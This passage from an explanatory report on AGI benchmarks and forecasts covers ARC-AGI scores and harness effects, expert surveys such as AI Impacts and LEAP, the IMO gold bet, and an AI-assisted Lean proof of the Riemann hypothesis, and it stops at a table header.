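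ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games it could solve, but that forecast proved wrong within months.

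Astra's 99.9% depends on its harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra's best score was 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% came from a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% on the other. Gemini 4 Argon's score rose from 49.8% to 97.5%.

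OpenAI had raised this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that agents do best when they can remember what they have done. According to the technology site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. A common harness is better for ranking models, but the harness that preserves reasoning seems fairer for judging what AI can do, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

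Perception also complicates the comparison with people. A person playing one of these games sees a picture, while a model may receive 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend mainly on perception rather than planning. If so, some of the early failures are stronger evidence that models had trouble reading the board than that they couldn't learn a new game.

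### Training towards the test

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing test questions, or using similar but distinct ones, to detect whether a developer has trained a system on the questions or close copies of them. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles secret. According to *Navigating ARC-AGI*, ARC-AGI-2 has about 1,000 public training puzzles and three further sets of 120 each: a public set, a semi-private set for testing commercial models, and a private set for judging the prize contest, in which systems run without internet access.

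Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on the format. By late 2025, some models' reasoning included the correct mapping from ARC's numbers to colors, although the prompt had not mentioned it. These models had very probably seen a lot of ARC data in training, so the format was no longer new to them, though they had not necessarily seen the hidden puzzles.

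The contest results make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the recent success on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in 2025 scored 24% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen won the first Grand Prize in December 2026 with 91.25%, according to *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026). Faisal reports that three other teams also passed the 85% threshold.

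A middling ARC score does not show that a system is general, because a specialist program can earn one. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on only the puzzles for an hour and a half, and it scored 44%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network. Neither system can hold a conversation or write an essay, and nothing in the rules prevents a specialist program from earning a very high score.

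Engineering around a model matters as much on the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports 16.5% on the hidden contest games for a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard with a system built on the same model. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, including agents that test hypotheses about a game and record the rules they have confirmed. People made those choices with this benchmark in mind, so if AGI means learning any new skill as efficiently as a person, the score partly reflects the engineers' work rather than the system's own ability to learn.

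### Whether the goalposts moved

When o3 beat ARC-AGI-1, critics accused the benchmark's makers of moving the goalposts. They complained that the test had "AGI" in its name, and that its makers had waited until a model passed to stress that it did not test for AGI. Defenders replied that passing had only ever been a necessary condition for AGI. Chollet wrote in January 2025 that he had designed ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. A model that failed had almost no ability to adapt, while a pass showed that a model had some ability but revealed little about how much.

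The charge of changing the story afterwards is plainly wrong for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize warned at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. o3's scores also support the defenders. A model that could learn new skills as people do should not have dropped from 87.5% to about 3% when the puzzles became somewhat harder, even allowing for differences between the o3 version tested in December 2024 and the one OpenAI released.

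But passing a necessary test is still evidence of AGI, as long as some systems that fall short of AGI would fail it. According to The Decoder, Chollet cited GPT-4.5's score of only about 10% on ARC, compared with more than 95% for people, as evidence that larger models were not becoming more generally intelligent. Anyone who found that persuasive should count the later high scores as evidence that models are becoming more generally intelligent. His narrower claim that size alone would not be enough holds up better, because the later systems also use far more computation to reason about each problem.

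*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. On this view, AGI has arrived when nobody can devise a test of learning that people pass and AI fails. The position is coherent, but it gives forecasters no specific event to predict, because passing any single version is necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

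The next version may not fit even that definition. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people can do the tasks, as they could in earlier versions, the test will still measure a gap between AI and people. But if only exceptional inventors can do them, an AI could match most humans and still fail, which would justify the complaint about moving goalposts.

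The framework of Hendrycks and colleagues is less open to this complaint because it fixes the end point at 100%, but that helps only if people use it. When Jensen Huang greeted GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to what he saw as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus had co-written *A Definition of AGI*, which sets out the framework. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes him for turning instead to ten requirements from a bet, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence. Grading GPT-6 Astra on the framework's ten abilities would have tested Huang's claim more directly, starting with whether the model could remember what a user had told it the day before.

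## Expert surveys that ask about tasks, occupations and AGI

Even a perfect score on a test of mental abilities would not show when AI could do most people's jobs. Some organizations ask experts for that date directly and, in the same surveys, ask about much narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or finishing an eight-hour programming task. Comparing the answers gives some idea of how much time experts expect between the narrow achievements and the broad outcomes, although their dates for the broad outcomes depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

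### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the first survey, it contacted 1,634 authors and received 352 responses, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For the third, it tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered them $50 each and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. That survey closed in October 2023, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the results in January 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

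The respondents knew AI well but had no special track record in forecasting. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would reach human level.

The 2023 survey listed 39 tasks, including folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. Each respondent considered four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

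AI Impacts also asked two versions of a question about human-level performance in general. Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. Others gave dates for full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted, and to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

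The time question also came in two versions. Half the respondents got the fixed-probability version and estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half got the fixed-year version and estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs should give matching answers to both, but in 2023 the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate and weight them equally, so the published date of 2047 combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

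To combine the answers, they fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves year by year. The table gives the years in which the averaged curve reaches 10% and 50%. The 50% date is not the median of the individual answers, although it is often cited as the median expert's forecast.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
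|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

### Why similar definitions gave dates 69 years apart

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large and complicated task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what occupation would be left. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet the 2023 survey put it 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

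The averaging accounts for some of this. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the individual answers and found that opinion on FAOL was polarized. By the fitted curves, one large camp thought FAOL by 2100 almost impossible and another thought it almost certain. The average of the two rises slowly, so a small change in the size of either camp can move the 50% date by decades. In Adamczewski's reconstruction, the averaged curve does not reach 80% until 2843. The fixed-year group also answered only for the next 50 years, so its contribution to a date like 2116 is extrapolated from the fitted curve. At the 10% level, where the curves stay closer to people's actual answers, HLMI and FAOL were only ten years apart.

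But the raw answers differ too. Among people asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those asked how likely each was within a fixed number of years, the median answer was 50% within 40 years for HLMI and only 10% within 50 years for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference would explain the gap only if respondents noticed that the other question lacked this assumption and also expected a catastrophe large enough to delay AI by decades, which seems unlikely. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when firms would actually replace their workers, perhaps because "full automation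 of labor" sounds like something that happens in workplaces.

Another possibility is that respondents associated "task" with something short and well specified, like the items on the list, and "occupation" with physical work, dealing with other people and deciding what needs doing. The order of the questions may have strengthened this effect. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Having just thought of such a job, they were likely to give a late date for all jobs.

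These last explanations seem the most plausible, because the same difference appears in the answers about particular tasks and occupations. Respondents expected the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to become automatable later than any of the 39 tasks, including solving a famous open problem in mathematics. When asked which jobs would be automated last, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

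The same survey therefore supports both "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" and "AI researchers expect it by 2116". Adamczewski found that the earlier date is far more widely reported. He recommends pooling the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling prevents people from picking the date they prefer, but it cannot show what the respondents had in mind.

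The general forecasts were also less stable than the specific ones. In the 14 months between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 50% dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Distant forecasts have more room to move, but the general forecasts also changed more in proportion. The expected waits for HLMI and FAOL each fell by about a third, while a one-year change for a task five to ten years away shortens the wait by 10% to 20%.

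If researchers had derived their HLMI dates from the remaining tasks, the two sets of forecasts should have moved more closely together. Researchers also should not have put HLMI in 2047, three years before AI was expected to solve a long-standing mathematical problem. These dates don't strictly contradict each other, because different people answered the questions and nobody knew for certain that humans could solve such problems. Still, many respondents seem to have given their impression of how fast AI was progressing rather than estimated when it would be able to do the hardest task on a long list.

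In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent also gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. These researchers expected much slower progress after HLMI than Metaculus forecasters expect after weak AGI, even though HLMI is a far more demanding starting point. The forecasters' median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28 months.

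### How the task forecasts fared

The task forecasts can be roughly checked. Outsiders cannot observe what a lab could do within a year if it tried, so in practice a task counts as achieved once someone has publicly done it. By early 2023, on a reasonable reading of the descriptions, AI had achieved about ten of the 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, compared with the roughly nine that the forecasts had implied.

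The forecasts erred in both directions, which that total doesn't show. Researchers in 2016 expected AI to write simple, readable Python code around 2026, and it was doing so by 2022. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, and AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened by early 2023. On the whole, AI progressed faster than expected in text and code and more slowly in robotics and games.

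For the 2023 survey, the most informative cases are the tasks that respondents thought furthest away.

| Task | Year of 50% chance, 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune an open language model | 2028 or earlier | Achieved |
| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Achieved |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2033 or earlier | Achieved |
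| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | No known demonstration |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Partly achieved |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

The strict wording of the last item allows no human input once the AI has the list of problems, so it is debatable whether the Riemann hypothesis counts. Even so, the forecast was roughly 24 years too late. The theorem-proving item is only partly achieved because it also requires AI to routinely come up with the theorems.

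The researchers were most wrong about mathematics. In 2016, their median forecast was that AI was 50 years away from proving journal-quality theorems. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical forecast for those theorems barely changed, even though the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier.

These early successes should move the expected date of HLMI only somewhat earlier, because HLMI requires AI to do every task, including the last one to be automated. Even if AI beat the forecasts by decades on most of the listed tasks, HLMI would not arrive until robots could wire a house cheaply. The same successes are much stronger evidence that an outcome consisting mainly of mathematics or programming will come early.

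### LEAP: AGI by 2050, eight-hour tasks by 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, asks the same people new questions over time so that their accuracy can be tracked. At its launch, the panel had more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave of questions, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

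LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

No test could establish all of this, so the question depends on whether more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

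People can easily leave out the assumption when they quote the date. Combining the median answers gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50). The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), which is in about 2057 by linear interpolation between the published points.

The same wave included a criterion based on METR's time horizons, which was that AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as the time people need for a task rises, so a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

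| Group | Eight-hour tasks at 80% success | AGI, if it comes before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 2047 |
| Public | 2037 | |

The experts' estimates put 20 years between the criterion and AGI, and the superforecasters' put 19. The panel therefore expects most of the progress toward AGI to come after an AI can reliably do a full day of programming. The definition suggests that the remaining years would be needed to extend AI to occupations other than software and to work that no program can grade, lower costs, develop a commercial product, and for a majority of experts to accept that AGI has arrived. If the overall date for AGI is nearer 2057 than 2050, the gap is even longer.

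The questions about HLMI and FAOL give reason to doubt that the 20 years is a careful measurement. LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, requires only 90% of the tasks in each job and allows a machine to cost five times as much as a person. Yet in 2026, after three years of rapid progress, the LEAP experts gave it a later date than the AI Impacts respondents had given HLMI in 2023. The panels differ, and LEAP also requires commercial availability and majority agreement, but it would be surprising if those additions outweighed everything that LEAP leaves out.

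The near-term forecasts were soon out of date. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By December the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Finishing such tasks often is not the same as finishing 80% of them, but it makes 2030 look late for the eight-hour criterion.

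The experts' forecasts implied that progress would slow sharply after 2026. They expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of that year, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But they did not expect that until 2030, which implies a doubling time of between two and a half and three years. Some experts may have had a reason to expect such a slowdown, or may have doubted that anyone would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. They may also have extrapolated a trend for the nearby date and relied on intuition for the distant one.

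Underestimates of this kind have been common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low. If the panel's date for the criterion is too late, its date for AGI may be too late as well. But part of the 20-year gap reflects the panel's judgment about everything that software tasks leave out, which a year of fast progress on METR's tasks does not test.

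LEAP's experts seem to share this view. In the first and eighth survey waves, they predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, even though models had improved in the nine months between the two waves.

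### The correction to LEAP's first results

The institute gave LEAP panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average answer for this scenario was 23%, which LEAP's first report wrongly described as the chance that the average expert gave it.

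A share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it anyway if it does not. Her expected share is

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.26, or 26%.

If she gave the single most likely share instead, she would answer 10%. The same belief can therefore lead her to answer 10%, 20% or 26%, depending on how she reads the question. At least one forecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. A description can also be the closest of the three without everything in it having come true.

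After outside readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot show which question each person had answered. The institute had a sensible reason for its wording, since it can count the panel's choices in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". The AGI question in the eighth wave can also be scored this way, and it avoids the confusion by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

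The first waves also included a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In 2026, AI substantially assisted in solving one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

### The AI Digest survey and the limits of accuracy on benchmarks

Forecasts for a single year can be scored much sooner. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year, and 421 took part. Most came through its newsletter or its posts on X, and they were not a typical group of experts. Half expected HLMI by 2030, compared with 2047 in the AI Impacts survey. The research group Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with what happened.

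| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues in Python projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
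| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, and only Cybench was off by as much as 20 percentage points. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would be reluctant to advertise high scores at hacking. The RE-Bench result is a little less certain than it looks, because it covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems and some of the strongest models had not been tested.

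The same people made less accurate predictions about events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. They also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

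Forecasters had mixed success in predicting OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance. The question on persuasion never resolved because OpenAI removed the category, which is a risk of tying a forecast to a company's own rules.

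Epoch AI suspects that the forecasters did better on benchmarks partly because they had more data to extrapolate from. Five benchmarks and a handful of other questions are too few to establish a general rule. The revenue result also doesn't fit the common complaint that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, since revenue was higher than even enthusiasts expected.

How accurately people forecast benchmark scores is a poor guide to whose AGI date to believe. On FrontierMath, for example, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, but over the whole survey the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. Forecasters can also agree on future scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point expected AGI around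 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark progress counts as progress towards AGI. RE-Bench illustrates why this is hard to settle. Its problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel projects and millions of lines of code, so a forecaster could predict every RE-Bench score correctly and still not know whether AI was close to doing that research.

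## Mathematics: the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics appeals to anyone who wants a criterion with a clear result, because a proof is either valid or not, while real AI research has no answer key. Two mathematical achievements became well-known early signs of powerful AI: a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which AI reached in 2025, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude completed in November 2026.

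### The bet on Olympiad gold

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points and requires a full written proof. About 8% of contestants win gold, which usually takes five complete solutions.

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected a fairly smooth rise with large economic effects along the way, while Yudkowsky expected less warning. They looked for a disagreement that would be settled within a few years and found one about the Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) reports that he gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

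Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, would rise from 30% to 50%. Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he was treating gold as twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Given his 8% probability of gold, this implies about a 13% chance of gold if transformative AI arrives by then and 6% otherwise. If no AI had won gold, his 25% would have fallen only to about 24%.

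Yudkowsky gave no such figures. Christiano accepted that a win would lend some support to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He put this support at one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. He later agreed that a much smaller change would be reasonable, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. He also thought the bet offered little evidence about whether progress is smooth in heavily funded fields, since theorem proving had attracted little investment.

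The terms of the bet took some work to settle. Yudkowsky disliked a rule, borrowed from an existing challenge, that the AI had to be open source before the contest, because a company might have the capability and not publish it. On the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a new model, which might have seen the answers in training, could win the bet by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano ruled that the AI had to exist before the Olympiad in question.

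In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 of 42 points on the Olympiad, enough for gold, according to an announcement that Willison reproduces. Google also reached gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. OpenAI's model did not solve problem 6 in 2025, so this forecast held up, but partly because of how he had defined the hardest problem. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. Christiano normally counted problem 6 as the hardest, but he used problem 3 instead if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. It also took several days, far beyond the time limit.

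Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) cautioned against reading much into a medal. The score needed for gold depends on how well the students do, so an AI could win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit machines. AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 was a long case-by-case analysis that no person would want to write. A creative solution would be more informative, but Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would produce one or solve either problem 3 or problem 6. OpenAI's model then scored 35 points by solving the first five problems, including problem 3. AI systems reached perfect scores in 2026, so the Olympiad is now saturated.

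### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no factors except one and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, but they follow no obvious pattern. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis by comparing the primes with a random process in which each whole number *x* above 1 has a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, independently of the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. According to the hypothesis, the true number of primes up to *n* never differs from the expected number under this process by much more than √*n*.

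For *n* = 1,000,000, the random process predicts about 78,627 primes. The actual number is 78,498, so the prediction is off by 129, which is well below √*n* = 1,000. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that the percentage error approaches zero as *n* grows, but they have not proved that the difference always stays this small relative to √*n*.

The usual, more technical statement is that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the hypothesis one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward.

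### How computers checked the proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. He published no conventional paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on the basis of four checks:

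1. The statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts have vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same output.
3. Alpöge's final theorem is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each logical step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

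The first and third checks guard against a valid proof of the wrong statement. The fourth guards against bugs in Lean. Aaronson mentions that past flaws in Lean allowed a proof of 0 = 1. For a false proof to be accepted, an AI would have needed to get it past all of the checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

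None of this required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it still relies on 13 statements it does not prove. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. Their objection matters if the outcome of interest is scientific understanding, but much less to a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do, because finding a valid argument was the hard part for 167 years.

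### What the human contributed

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he identified the real setting in which the same combination might work. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

The proof adapts an argument by Sergei Stepanov that works for function fields, a simpler counterpart of the whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, roughly how many times a function equals zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Ideas from function fields led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating multiplicity with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude then suggested using a chain of √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to make mathematicians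 "fall out of their chairs".

Earlier AI results also helped. Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, and ends with the general proof on November 16. One of OpenAI's results showed that the zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the line on which the hypothesis places them. In August, a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new result about the zeros. At the time, Scientific American judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than before, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

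The credit is hard to divide more exactly because Anthropic has not released the full logs. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, doubts that Alpöge's role was trivial but has seen nobody suggest that he would have succeeded without Claude. Other AI agents have since produced serious proofs with no human input, so research-level mathematics does not always require a human guide, even if this proof did.

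### What forecasters expected

Almost nobody expected the proof in 2026. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 just days before the announcement. About a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so people probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035. But in July the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s.

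One clear warning had come on September 8, when OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It could be partly discounted because mathematicians already had a promising approach. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes a rival effort by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge that built on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that even after OpenAI's announcement, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

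A year earlier, the LEAP expert panel had asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of these problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% by 2030. The experts' figure for 2040 was 60%, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents as a sign that they expected major progress. AI then helped solve two of the problems within 15 months.

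Events with a 20% chance do happen, and the question's rules gave forecasters a reason to assign low probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. Clay requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. Forecasters answering for 2030 therefore had to estimate the chance that a solution would be published by 2028.

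The forecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, had read these rules closely. He gave 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. His 40% may be higher than the panel's 20% partly because he took seriously a prediction by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that a solution was perhaps a year and a half away. The rules can't explain the panel's 60% by 2040, though, because that date leaves Clay plenty of time. Experts who had foreseen what happened in 2026 would have answered close to 100%.

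### How the wording decides what counts

AI helped solve two Millennium problems in 2026, but LEAP's question for 2027 will still resolve "no" because the required two years will not have passed by then. Other questions about the same achievement have different conditions.

| Question | Role of the AI | Recognition | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
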